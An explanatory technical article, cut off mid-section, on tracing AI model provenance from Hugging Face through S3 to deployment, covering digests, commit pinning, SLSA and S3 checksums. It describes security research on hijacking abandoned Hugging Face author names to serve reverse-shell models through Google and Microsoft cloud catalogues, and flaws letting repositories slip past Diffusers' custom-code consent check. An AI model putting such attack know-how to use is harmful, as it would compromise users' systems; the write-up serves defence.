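# Tracing the provenance of AI models and datasets from model hub to deployment

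## What a provenance record has to establish

The provenance of an AI model is the record of where its files came from, who produced them and by what process. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers frequently start from a model that somebody else has trained and published on a model hub, a public service that hosts and distributes models and datasets. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosts over 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). The files usually pass through several more systems before they reach the finished product. These systems may belong to different companies and keep different records, and whoever operates the product may later need a provenance record to trace the files back to the hub.

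Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, use "traceability" to mean the ability to list and verify every ancestor and descendant of any file in a system. They argue that current AI systems lack it and that their lineage "can hardly be approximated".

### From the hub to the endpoint

A team that wants a model to answer its customers' questions might download a language model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of sample conversations from Hugging Face. It copies both to Amazon S3, an object storage service that keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets. The team then uses Amazon SageMaker, a managed training service, to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the team's dataset, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to suit the task. A server loads the new weights and answers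 requests at a network address called an endpoint. Months later, someone may ask exactly what is running there.

An artifact is any file or set of files that this pipeline consumes or produces, including the weights, the dataset, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model reads. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for software provenance, defines an artifact as an immutable blob of data. Changing one byte of the weights therefore creates a different artifact, even if the filename stays the same.

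The team needs a way to tell such artifacts apart without comparing them byte by byte, because its model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a digest of 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one, so a matching digest identifies the exact bytes.

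Hugging Face stores each model in a repository that runs on Git, the version control system programmers use for code. A revision is one fixed state of that repository, identified by the ID of a commit (a saved change). A note that the team used "the main branch" is much weaker evidence of which revision it used, because that branch changes whenever the publisher adds a commit.

A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a key or identity vouched for particular bytes. If the publisher has signed the weights, in a format such as OpenSSF Model Signing, the team can check the signature after the download and again on the copy in S3, without having to trust the model hub or S3. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a process. An attestation for the training job might record the digests of the model and dataset the job read and of the weights it wrote.

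Lineage is the part of provenance that links an artifact to the artifacts from which it derives. Here, the fine-tuned weights derive from the base model and the dataset. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), makes roughly the same distinction. It defines lineage as covering the transformations, and provenance as also including the infrastructure and the cryptographic signatures on inputs and outputs.

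### Names, locations and digests

The team can refer to its base model by name (the publisher and model name on Hugging Face), by location (its address in S3) or by digest. People use the three interchangeably in conversation, and many provenance problems arise when they also do so in records.

A file's contents can change while its name stays the same. The publisher may upload corrected weights, or the team's own engineers may quantize the model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that operators often keep the original name for the quantized version, although its numerical behaviour differs. The problem is worse with datasets because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues observe, people clean, copy and extend them, often without giving the result a new version number. A file's location is also unreliable,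 because anyone with write access to a storage bucket may be able to put a different file at the same address.

A file's digest changes whenever its bytes do. It stays the same when the file moves from Hugging Face to S3, where the location is new and the name may be lost. But nobody can find the file or its maker from the digest alone. A useful record therefore keeps the name, location and digest, and SLSA's provenance format has separate fields for them. In one of its examples, someone requests a build from the main branch of a Git repository, and the record keeps both the branch name and the commit it pointed to at the time.

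If the team first computes a digest after the files are in S3, it can detect any later change there, but not a substitution that happened during the download, because it will have computed the digest from the substituted files.

### Four questions about a deployed model

A provenance record has to let the team check that the file on the server contains the exact bytes it should. The team can do this by recomputing the file's digest and comparing it with one from a source it trusts. Without that check, users can download a malicious file from the correct address, as happened with Codecov, a company that makes software-testing tools. According to SLSA, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the cloud storage bucket from which Codecov's users downloaded directly. A digest stored in the same bucket would have helped little, since an attacker who can replace the file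 may be able to replace the digest too.

*Who published the files?* A malicious file also has a valid digest. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a proof-of-concept attack that altered a popular model to spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a legitimate-looking repository path. Anyone who compared the download with the digest on that page would have found a match. A signature from an identity the user already had reason to expect would have helped. However, the publisher who uploads a model may not be the one who trained it. The publisher's signature establishes that these are the bytes the publisher meant to release, but not whether somebody changed them between the training job and the upload.

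*What were they derived from?* SLSA's example is The Great Suspender, a browser extension. An attacker published software under that name that did not come from its purported source code. A similar failure can happen with models even without an attacker. Suppose the team trains only an adapter, a small file of additional weights that works on top of an unchanged base model. The adapter needs the exact version of the base it was trained with, and according to Cesarano and Monperrus, its behaviour on any other version is undefined. They add that no dependency specification expresses this pairing and no tool enforces it. If the record gives only the name of the base, and the publisher has since updated the weights under that name, the server may well load a mismatched pair and return plausible but somewhat worse answers.

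*Which deployments must the operators recall if one input proves bad?* Answering this requires tracing forward from an input to everything that descends from it. LAION-5B is a dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand cases of child sexual abuse material in it. Their report recommended that developers deprecate the models trained on the dataset and stop distributing them where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that nobody could automate this, because no software connected the dataset to its descendants.

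A good record of the team's own inputs would answer the third question and only part of the fourth. If the dataset turns out to be bad, the team can check its record to see whether it used the dataset, but the dataset's publisher cannot reach the team unless it can search that record or somebody passes the warning down the chain. An AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, can supply the entries for the record, but somebody still has to connect each organisation's list with the next one's.

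### Copying and transforming

When the team copies the weights from Hugging Face to S3, every byte should arrive unchanged, and so should the digest. That makes a copy easy to verify after the fact, even when nobody wrote down that it took place: two files with one digest are the same artifact. (An archive is a small trap here. A ZIP file of the weights has its own digest, and the original ones reappear only when someone unpacks it.)

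A transformation produces new bytes and therefore a new digest. Hash functions are designed so that even a slight change in the input produces a digest that does not resemble the old one. As a result, nobody can tell from the digests of a base model and a fine-tuned model that one descends from the other. Connecting them requires a record of the link.

| Step | Inputs | Digest afterwards | Would a repeat give the same bytes? |
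|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One artifact | Same | Yes |
| Converting the file format | One model | New | Typically |
| Quantizing | One model | New | Usually, given the same software and settings |
| Merging | Two or more models | New | Usually, since it is arithmetic on finished weights |
| Fine-tuning | A model and a dataset | New | Usually not |

How serious a missing link is depends on the last column. If the team suspects that a quantized file came from a certain parent, it can quantize that parent again and compare digests. It has to guess the parent and the settings correctly, but a match is then strong evidence. A missing link is harder to recover after merging, which combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them. The child then has several parents, each with its own history, and if the record omits one, nobody will think to search that branch of the ancestry.

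### Why a rerun does not restore a lost record

Losing the build log for compiled software is often only a nuisance, because the source code is in version control and a developer can run the build again. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs give bit-for-bit identical output, an outsider can also run it and compare digests. A mismatch is a sign of tampering or of an undeclared input. Reproducibility is an attainable standard for compiled software, although plenty of software falls short of it, and SLSA does not require it because some builds are hard to make reproducible.

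Training mostly does not meet this standard. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A graphics processor performs many such additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. The training software may also choose different routines for the same operation. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, and Cesarano and Monperrus say the differences compound over millions of steps. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines then end with different weights. If a team reran its SageMaker job and got a new digest, it still would not know whether the old weights were genuine.

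A more basic obstacle to rerunning a training job is missing information about what the job was. Perfectly repeatable arithmetic would not solve this. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that training often consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records, and that some training libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running. A compiler's inputs are normally still in the repository after a build, but the exact version of a dataset used in training may no longer exist anywhere.

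Somebody has to capture the record while the job runs. The Google paper describes three ways to do it. Engineers can build logging into the libraries that read datasets and write models, but this misses any job that reads its data another way. They can use the storage system's own access logs, which cover every file but are hard to match to particular models and datasets. Or they can run each job in a sandbox that blocks any input missing from a declared list. This is the cleanest solution, but it requires the whole organisation to work that way.

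An attacker who controls the training cluster can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers, and the weights can still get a valid attestation. No outsider can expose the fraud by repeating the job. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that attestation moves the trust from the artifact to whoever attests. Their most practical suggestion is to reduce how much of the process depends on this trust. For the team, that would mean comparing digests to check the download and the S3 copy, and repeating any quantization to check its output. Only the fine-tuning job would then depend on trusting whoever attests to it.

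How far a provenance record can be trusted depends on who creates it and how easily others could forge it, and SLSA's *Build* track grades records on this basis. At level 1, provenance exists but is trivial to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the provenance itself, which protects against tampering after the build. At level 3, the platform must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing keys out of reach of the user's build steps, which makes tampering during the build difficult too. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting SLSA for models and found the higher levels particularly challenging, because training takes a long time, uses large resources and is hard to sandbox.

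Cesarano and Monperrus go further and argue that SLSA can represent only deterministic steps with a single parent. The single-parent claim seems too harsh, since SLSA's format lists the artifacts a build used, and that list can include both a base model and a dataset. The weakness is that the list may be incomplete, because its completeness is only "best effort" even at level 3. A training job could have valid level 3 provenance that omits one of its datasets, which may be the one a recall needs to trace.

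### Origin and safety

A complete and truthful record would still not show that the model is safe to use. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and a signature on a harmful file verifies like any other. The file format does not guarantee safety either. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two tools with loading methods documented as secure, and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities. Each allowed a crafted model file to run arbitrary code on the machine that loaded it. The maintainers have since issued fixes, but a provenance record would not have revealed any of the vulnerabilities.

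No one can determine a model's behaviour by reading its weights, so the team has to test the model, and those tests cover a small fraction of possible inputs. Provenance lets the team use the results later. If the weights on the server have the same digest as the weights the team tested, the results apply to the model the server has loaded. Test results for the base model do not carry over in this way to the fine-tuned model, which is a new artifact and needs its own tests.

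## Abandoned Hugging Face names that reached Google and Microsoft clouds

The team in the example asks for its base model by name. On Hugging Face, the name is a path of the form Author/ModelName, where the author is the account of a person or an organisation. Two accounts cannot hold the same author name at once, but one account can take over a name that another has given up. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat research group, show in *Model Namespace Reuse* how attackers could exploit this. They registered abandoned author names and uploaded their own models under the old paths. Google's and Microsoft's clouds then deployed those models in place of the originals.

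### What a path on the hub leads to

A program that downloads a model by path alone gets the latest commit on the default branch of the repository at that path. Git computes each commit's ID by hashing the files, the commit's date and message, and the previous commit's ID, so in practice nobody can change the files without changing the ID.

Cloning a Git repository downloads every past version of every file, which is impractical when a single file of model weights takes up several gigabytes. Hugging Face therefore keeps a small pointer file in Git and puts the weights in remote storage. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer holds the SHA-256 digest of the weights and their size in bytes. Any change to the weights therefore changes the pointer and the ID of the commit that contains it. The team can use a commit ID to look up the digest that the weights for that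 commit should have.

The hub recently changed how it stores the files behind its pointers. It used to rely on Git LFS (Large File Storage), which stores every version of a large file whole. It now uses Xet, which cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores each distinct chunk once. *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that the company had moved 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes by July 2025. A Xet pointer keeps the file's SHA-256 digest and size, and adds a separate hash for finding the file in the new storage. A digest saved in a provenance record in 2023 should therefore still match the same file today.

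The digest also stays the same if someone uploads the same weights to a second repository, whereas the commit ID changes because the dates and histories differ.

### How a name changes hands

A publisher can rename a repository or transfer it to another organisation in which the publisher has the necessary rights. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old path to the new one, on its website and in its programming libraries, so existing software keeps working. Hugging Face does not take names away from inactive accounts, according to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. But Saraf and Balassiano found that when publishers deleted their accounts, Hugging Face released the names and anyone could register them.

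They illustrate the problem with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Suppose DentalAI deletes its account. A clinic's software that requests DentalAI/toothfAIry then gets an HTTP 404 ("not found") error and stops working. An attacker registers the name DentalAI and uploads a doctored model as toothfAIry, and the software starts working again. The outage gives the clinic's engineers a reason to investigate, but there is no such warning for anyone who installs the software after the takeover, or whose machines did not need to download the model while the name was free.

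Suppose instead that another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the DentalAI account. Requests for the old path receive the code 307, a redirect to Dentalligence/toothfAIry, which the software follows automatically. Existing code keeps working, and most users will not notice that the model has moved. If an attacker now registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, the new repository overrides the redirect. The same request can then return the attacker's model instead of the genuine one, with no error. An engineer watching for redirects would see one disappear, which looks like a return to normal.

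Vulnerable names are therefore much easier to find than hijacked ones. A vulnerable name has either a missing author or a redirect away from an author who no longer exists, and both signs disappear once somebody registers the name.

The weakness is older than AI hubs. In *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos, a security researcher at the software company Sonatype, told Hackread that the Unit 42 attack was "essentially repo-jacking by another name". GitHub, where programmers share code, also redirects renamed repositories, and in *Renaming a repository* it warns owners that reusing the old name breaks the redirect. GitHub does not redirect calls to actions, which are reusable steps in other people's automated workflows. If an owner renames an action's repository, workflows that use the old name fail with the error "repository not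 found". This is less convenient than a redirect, but it alerts users to the rename.

Hugging Face had known about the renaming version since at least 2023, when the security company Legit Security described it under the name AIJacking. For *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted*, the company's researchers used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect the names of models that the hub had once listed. They requested each one and looked for redirects from accounts that had since been renamed. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive had not saved every page. One account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, had been renamed from sberbank-ai to ai-forever, and the researchers were able to take over the old name.

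Hugging Face replied that it already had an internal mechanism for retiring popular names. It had not retired sberbank-ai, which staff added to the blocklist by hand after the report. In *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, Legit Security co-founder Liav Caspi told The Information that handling less popular names manually might not scale. His concern seems justified, since two years later Unit 42 researchers could still register names whose models large cloud providers were offering to customers. Popularity on the hub may also be the wrong test, because a model with few downloads can matter a great deal if a cloud catalogue lists it.

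### The demonstrations on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry

Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue called Model Garden, from which customers can deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark beside a model means Google has verified that it will deploy on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano looked up the listed models' authors on Hugging Face and found several models that were still marked as verified even though their authors had deleted their accounts.

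The researchers registered one of these author names and created a model under the original path, with code that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the machine running the model back to their own server that let them issue commands to that machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the endpoint's environment, a dedicated container with limited scope inside Google's cloud. An attacker who controls such a container could plausibly read the requests that reach the model or change its answers. The researchers removed the backdoor after showing that it worked.

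The green check mark indicated that a model at this path would run. It did not tie the path to specific files, so it remained when the files at that path disappeared. If the catalogue had stored the original commit ID with the path and requested that commit, the deployment would have failed.

The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The researchers found catalogue entries whose authors had left Hugging Face, registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell. This gave them the Azure endpoint's permissions, which Unit 42 describes as an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment.

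It was not obvious from outside that Azure would fetch the files at that moment. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, asked on the company's support forum whether Azure downloaded such models in real time or kept its own copy. The demonstration answers this for at least one model, since the files that ran on Azure were ones the researchers had uploaded to Hugging Face.

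Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, whose authors have disappeared, and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them. If the scan checks only whether the author exists, an attacker can avoid it by registering a released name before the next scan. The researchers do not describe the scan in enough detail to tell whether Google checks anything more.

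### Catalogues and code that repeat the name

The catalogues spread the problem to people who have never used Hugging Face. Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face, and Unit 42 found that several of them had names open to reuse. Someone who downloads such a model from Kaggle may record Kaggle as its source. A trace that stops at the last catalogue leaves out Hugging Face, where the substitution would happen.

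Unit 42 also searched GitHub for open-source projects whose code fetches models from Hugging Face. It extracted the model names and checked whether each model's author had deleted their account, leaving the account name available. Thousands of projects, including some well-known and highly starred ones, contained at least one such model name. In some projects, the name was a default value, so a user who ran the program without choosing a model would get whatever was at that path. In others, it appeared in documentation or example notebooks, which people copy code from.

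These figures count exposed projects. They do not show how many were compromised or how many people run the affected code, and Saraf and Balassiano describe no case in which a criminal had already taken one of the names. They did demonstrate that the attack works from start to finish on two major clouds, and that an attacker needs only to register a free account.

### What Hugging Face and Microsoft have changed

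When Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025, they reported a fix only for Google. They had also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, and wrote that the risk still existed. It is unclear whether Hugging Face still lets new users register the names of deleted accounts. Permanently retiring these names would prevent anyone else from taking them over, but publishers who deleted an account by mistake would need a way to get their name back.

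Microsoft has changed more, though not necessarily in response to this research. In May 2025, when it expanded its Azure catalogue to more than ten thousand Hugging Face models, Microsoft (2025) said it would also work with Hugging Face to host certain model weights on Azure. Hugging Face (2026) said in July that for a newer service, Foundry Managed Compute, Microsoft pulls the weights from the hub once and stores them in Azure, so deployments need no network access to Hugging Face. An attacker who takes over a name after that pull cannot change what existing customers run. The service offers thousands of models and is still in preview.

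The collection also accepts only Safetensors, a file format that stores numbers and no executable code. It excludes models that need custom code to load, unless reviewers have examined them rigorously. These rules should stop the kind of reverse shell that Unit 42 used. They would not stop someone from substituting weights that load normally but give subtly wrong answers, and the defense against that depends on whether the one pull fetched the right files. Before storing the weights, the service validates them against the model card, the description published with a model on the hub, but whoever controls the path also writes that card.

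A customer who wants to trace a deployed model back to the hub needs to know which commit it came from. In Hugging Face's deployment example, the model is "version 1" of an entry in Microsoft's registry, which is not a commit ID on the hub. The customer can complete the trace only if somebody recorded which commit Microsoft pulled when it created version 1, and Hugging Face does not mention such a record in its announcement.

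### Pinning a revision

Unit 42 first advises developers to pin the revision by adding a commit ID to the request, so that the hub returns that commit instead of the latest one. This takes one extra argument in the line of code that loads the model. The argument also accepts a branch name, which gives much less protection. The table compares the two kinds of request.

| State of the old path | Request by path alone | Request pinned to a commit |
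|---|---|---|
| The publisher still has the model there | Latest commit | Pinned commit |
| The publisher has transferred the model, and the redirect works | New owner's latest commit | Pinned commit, if the new owner has kept it |
| The publisher has deleted the account, and the name is free | Error | Error |
| An attacker has registered the name | Attacker's latest commit | Error, because the new repository lacks the commit |

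The last row shows why it helps to pin a download to a commit ID. Legit Security explains that if someone has hijacked the name, the pinned download fails, which causes an outage but prevents a silent substitution. An attacker who had kept a full clone of the original repository could push its old history back to the hub and make the pinned request succeed, but the request would return the original files, since different files would have a different commit ID.

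Pinning a commit does not keep its files available. If the publisher deletes the repository, the team cannot get the pinned commit unless it has already made a private copy.

Pinning a commit also doesn't protect a team that first looks up the model after an attacker has taken the name. The team will pin the attacker's commit and receive the same malicious files every time. A publisher's signature could expose the substitution.

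A team that pins a revision still relies on the hub to serve the right files. It can reduce this reliance by recording the SHA-256 digest when it first chooses the revision and checking each later download against it. This would catch altered files, whether the hub served them because of a fault or a break-in. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had modified its public models.

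Pinning one commit may not cover everything the program loads. Unit 42's sample code fetches the tokenizer and the weights in two separate calls, and a developer who adds the commit ID to only one of them leaves the other unpinned. Some models also need custom code from a second repository, with its own owner and history. A customer who deploys from a cloud catalogue may never write the code that contains the model's path, and so depends on the catalogue's operator to pin the model.

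### When the check and the download see different files

Even a single call can contain several requests. Diffusers is a Hugging Face library for running models that generate images, video and audio, and developers download it about seven million times a month. Some repositories include custom Python code, which could do anything on the machine that loads it, so Diffusers refuses to run such code unless the user has explicitly agreed. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) of Zafran Labs, a security research group, describe several ways around this safeguard.

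One of these is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Diffusers first downloaded the repository's configuration file and checked whether it called for custom code. If it did not, the library downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. Unless the user had pinned a revision, each request looked up the latest commit. Somebody with write access could add a commit between the two requests, so that the library checked a harmless version and then downloaded and ran a different one.

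The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so hitting one chosen victim is impractical. They argue that the owner of a popular repository could switch the files back and forth and catch some of the many people downloading it. This is plausible, but they report no such attack, and their 0.3-second figure comes from local testing. The flaw affects only machines that do not already have the files in their local cache.

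Pinning fixes this flaw completely. Both requests return the same content when the user has specified a commit ID, according to the security advisory that Positive Technologies republished as *PT-2026-42205 · Pypi · Diffusers* (2026). Pinning would not have helped with two related flaws that another researcher reported. When a user combined a model from one repository with custom code from another, the safeguard searched only the model's repository and missed the custom code. When the model came from a folder on the user's own machine, the library skipped the step that contained the check. Hugging Face released version 0.38.0 of diffusers at the end of April 2026, six weeks after Zafran's report. That version fixed all three flaws by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

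Zaban and Shani found a similar weakness in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. Transformers records the commit ID when it fetches the configuration file and reuses that ID for most later downloads, but some parts of the library do not pass it on. A user who has reviewed a repository's code and agreed to run it may receive newer code that nobody has reviewed. The library prints a warning about the new version but still runs it. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

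Both timing flaws could also hinder a later investigation. Zaban and Shani note that a publisher could briefly add malicious code, revert the change and remove the commit from the repository's history. An investigator who followed the team's record back to the hub would then find no trace of the malicious version the team had loaded. The team would need digests of the files it received to show that they were different.

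## Copying a model into Amazon S3

With a private copy, the team can keep using its base model after the publisher deletes the repository or a stranger takes over the publisher's name. The team in the example keeps its copy in S3, which is part of Amazon Web Services (AWS). S3 checks that a file arrives intact, but it has no built-in field for where the file came from, so tracing the copy back to the hub later depends on what the team records when it makes the copy.

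### What the download leaves on disk

Hugging Face's download library first saves the model in a cache, a folder on the machine that requested it. The layout of this folder is a fairly good provenance record. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the outermost folder's name contains the repository's name, so files from julien-c/EsperBERTo-small go into models--julien-c--EsperBERTo-small. Inside it, each downloaded revision has a folder named after its commit ID. That folder contains symbolic links to the real files elsewhere in the cache, and each large file there has its SHA-256 digest as its filename.

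An engineer can therefore read the repository, commit and digest from the cache without contacting the hub. The cache also has a file called refs/main that contains a commit ID, but the library updates it when somebody downloads from the main branch again, so it may not match the files the engineer is copying. The digest in the filename needs checking too. It is the value the hub reported, and it stays the same if a disk error later corrupts the file, so the engineer should recompute it before the upload. (On Windows machines where symbolic links are unavailable, the cache does not use digests as filenames at all.)

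The digest of the weights file cannot replace the commit ID. In Hugging Face's example, two revisions share the same weights file but have different README.md files. Someone who has only the digest cannot tell which revision's README.md, configuration or tokenizer belongs with the weights.

Publishers declare a model's license and parent model in its model card, README.md. If the engineer uploads only the weights with AWS's command-line tool, the tool follows the symbolic link and uploads the bytes, but most of the other information is not uploaded.

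| Information on the hub | Where the cache keeps it | In S3 after a plain upload of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Outermost folder's name | Missing |
| Commit ID | Revision folder's name | Missing |
| SHA-256 of the weights | Filename of the real file | Missing |
| File size | The file itself | Present |
| License | README.md | Missing |
| Declared parent | README.md | Missing |

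Uploading the whole revision folder would preserve the license and the declared parent, because README.md contains both and would be copied with the weights. The repository name and commit would still have to be recorded separately in S3.

### Keys, version IDs and ETags

The simplest place to record a model's source is the object key, which is the object's name within its bucket. The engineer chooses the key, and one that contains the repository and commit is much more useful than `base-model/model.safetensors`. The key doesn't guarantee the object's contents, because a later upload can store different bytes under it.

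Versioning is off by default in S3 buckets. If the team enables it, S3 assigns a version ID to each new object. The ID identifies the upload and does not depend on the file's contents, so uploading the same file twice produces two version IDs.

S3 also gives every object an ETag, or entity tag, which changes when the contents change. People often assume that it is the file's MD5 digest. MD5 is an older hash function, and researchers have known how to construct different files with the same MD5 digest since 2004, so even a true MD5 digest is weak evidence against an attacker. The ETag often isn't one anyway. AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3* gives these conditions:

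- If the file arrived in a single request and is unencrypted or encrypted with keys that S3 manages (the default), the ETag is the MD5 digest of its contents.
- If it arrived in a single request but the encryption uses keys from AWS's Key Management Service or keys that the customer supplies, the ETag is not an MD5 digest of the contents.
- If it arrived as a multipart upload, in which the client sends the file in pieces, the ETag is not an MD5 digest of the contents under any form of encryption.

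Model weights nearly always fall under the last condition. A single upload request can carry at most 5 GB, so larger files need a multipart upload. Publishers often split the weights of a large model into several smaller files, but these are usually uploaded in parts too, because AWS's command-line tool switches to multipart uploads at 8 MB by default.

### Two ETags for one file

Suppose the team's weights are a single file of exactly 14 GiB (14,336 MiB). One engineer uploads it in 1,792 parts, using the default part size of 8 MiB. A colleague who wants faster transfers has raised the part size to 16 MiB, as in an example command from AWS's *How do I improve data transfer performance*, and uploads the same file in 896 parts.

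S3 computes the MD5 digest of each part, joins these digests end to end and computes the MD5 digest of the result. It then adds a dash and the number of parts. For the first upload, writing ‖ for joining end to end:

ETag = MD5( MD5(part 1) ‖ MD5(part 2) ‖ … ‖ MD5(part 1,792) ), followed by "-1792"

An MD5 digest is 16 bytes long, so the last step hashes 28,672 bytes for the first upload and 14,336 for the second. The two ETags have different endings and almost certainly different digests, even though the two objects are identical byte for byte.

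Classmethod's *I checked the ETag and SHA-256 of a file uploaded to S3* shows the same effect in a small test. The author uploaded a 20 MiB file once in a single request and once in three parts. The ETags differed, and so did the values in S3's ChecksumSHA256 field.

A script that looks for duplicate models by comparing ETags would miss the team's two copies. The ETag is still of some use if the team has the original file and knows the part size, since it can repeat the calculation. Dividing the file size by the number after the dash usually gives the part size. For example, 14,336 MiB divided by 1,792 is 8 MiB. This may not work if the team encrypts with its own keys, because the ETag may not come from the MD5 digests of the unencrypted parts.

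### Full-object and composite checksums

S3 stores a separate checksum with each object, and the uploader can choose the algorithm. In April 2026, AWS increased the number of available algorithms to ten (*Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms*, 2026). A full-object checksum covers the whole file. A composite checksum combines the checksums of the parts, much as the multipart ETag does, so it depends on where the part boundaries fall.

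The table shows which kinds of checksum AWS supports for multipart uploads. The last column shows whether each algorithm would detect a deliberate substitution as well as an accidental error.

| Algorithm | Full-object | Composite | Resists deliberate substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-64/NVME (the default) | Yes | No | No |
| CRC-32, CRC-32C | Yes | Yes | No |
| XXHash64, XXHash3, XXHash128 | No | Yes | No |
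| MD5, SHA-1 | No | Yes | Weakly |
| SHA-256, SHA-512 | No | Yes | Yes |

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a short value that detects transmission errors. S3 can receive a file's parts in parallel and then compute the full-object CRC from the CRCs of the parts. SHA-256 hashes can't be combined this way, so a full-object SHA-256 has to be computed over the whole file in order.

The algorithms that produce a full-object checksum for a multipart upload are a problem for provenance because an attacker can defeat them. With the default CRC-64/NVME, the team's two uploads would have the same checksum, which is good evidence that neither was damaged by accident. But an attacker who changes the weights can adjust a few other bytes to restore the old CRC. The hub's pointer file also doesn't contain a CRC to compare with the one from S3.

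If an engineer selects SHA-256 for a multipart upload, S3 stores a composite value, the SHA-256 of the parts' SHA-256 digests. This value will not match the digest that the hub lists, so the engineer might wrongly conclude that somebody had tampered with the file. The engineer also loses the full-object CRC, because S3 stores at most one checksum per object, according to AWS's *Working with object metadata*.

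Copying an object can also change its checksum. When S3 copies an object in a single operation, it computes the new checksum directly over the whole object. AWS warns that if the original was a multipart upload, the checksum changes even though the data is the same.

### Keeping the hub's digest

The team can avoid these problems by checking the file against the hub's SHA-256 during the upload and keeping its own record of the hash. AWS publishes a sample Java program that does most of this. The program reads the file in 5 MiB pieces and uploads each as a part, with a checksum that S3 verifies. It also computes a SHA-256 for the whole file from these pieces. Before S3 assembles the parts, the program compares the result with a value supplied by the programmer and cancels the upload if they differ. Using the hub's SHA-256 as that value prevents a corrupted or substituted file from becoming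 an object in the bucket.

The sample program then saves the digest as a tag, a short label attached to the object. An object can have up to ten tags, and anyone with the right permission can change them later. Tags are also a good place to record the license, because access policies can refer to them. For example, the team could block its production servers from reading models tagged with a non-commercial license.

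User-defined metadata is a better place for the digest, repository and commit. The uploader sends it at the start of a multipart upload and cannot edit it afterwards without making a new copy of the object. It can hold 2 KB, which is plenty for a 64-character digest, a 40-character commit ID and a few names.

The full model card may not fit. For longer records, S3 has offered annotations since June 2026. These are text attachments of up to 1 MiB each, which the team can add only after the upload. AWS's *Annotating your objects* lists data lineage and audit trails among their uses. Annotations are convenient for this, but they are poor evidence because anyone with permission can overwrite or delete them, and S3 keeps no earlier versions, even in a bucket with versioning enabled.

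S3 does not check that the text is true, wherever the team puts it, so an uploader can write any repository name into the metadata. Someone could also replace both the object and its metadata. To guard against this, the team should keep a second copy of the digest in a manifest, a file that lists the team's artifacts with their digests and locations. The manifest should be stored where people with write access to the bucket cannot change it.

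The metadata also helps the team find copies of a model that its publisher has withdrawn. An optional feature called S3 Metadata copies objects' tags, user-defined metadata and annotations into tables that the team can query. One query could find every object labeled with the model's repository, but it would miss any that an engineer uploaded without a label.

### Checking a copy that is already in the bucket

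Many teams will have uploaded their models without any of this. They can still compare a stored file with the hub's digest, because S3 can compute a full-object SHA-256 on data at rest, even for a file uploaded in parts. AWS's *Compute checksums* describes the operation, which runs as a batch job and writes its results to a report. This avoids downloading the 14 GiB, but the team must trust AWS's calculation. The report can take a few hours, or up to a week for files in some archive storage, and the job cannot process objects encrypted with customer-supplied keys.

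S3 writes the digest in Base64, while Hugging Face uses hexadecimal, so the team has to convert one into the other before comparing them. For example, the digest that begins with zVLY in Classmethod's test begins with cd52d8 in hexadecimal.

*Checksum Verification*, from the digital preservation service DuraCloud, describes regular use of this operation. DuraCloud runs such reports on its main storage and on a replica, and investigates if the digests or version IDs differ. This detects damage after the upload, but checking the initial upload still requires the hub's digest.

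If the digests match, the team has traced the stored weights to a file on the hub. The match doesn't show which commit they came from, because several revisions may share the file. If the publisher has deleted the repository and nobody saved the digest, the team may have nothing to compare against.

### Versioning and Object Lock

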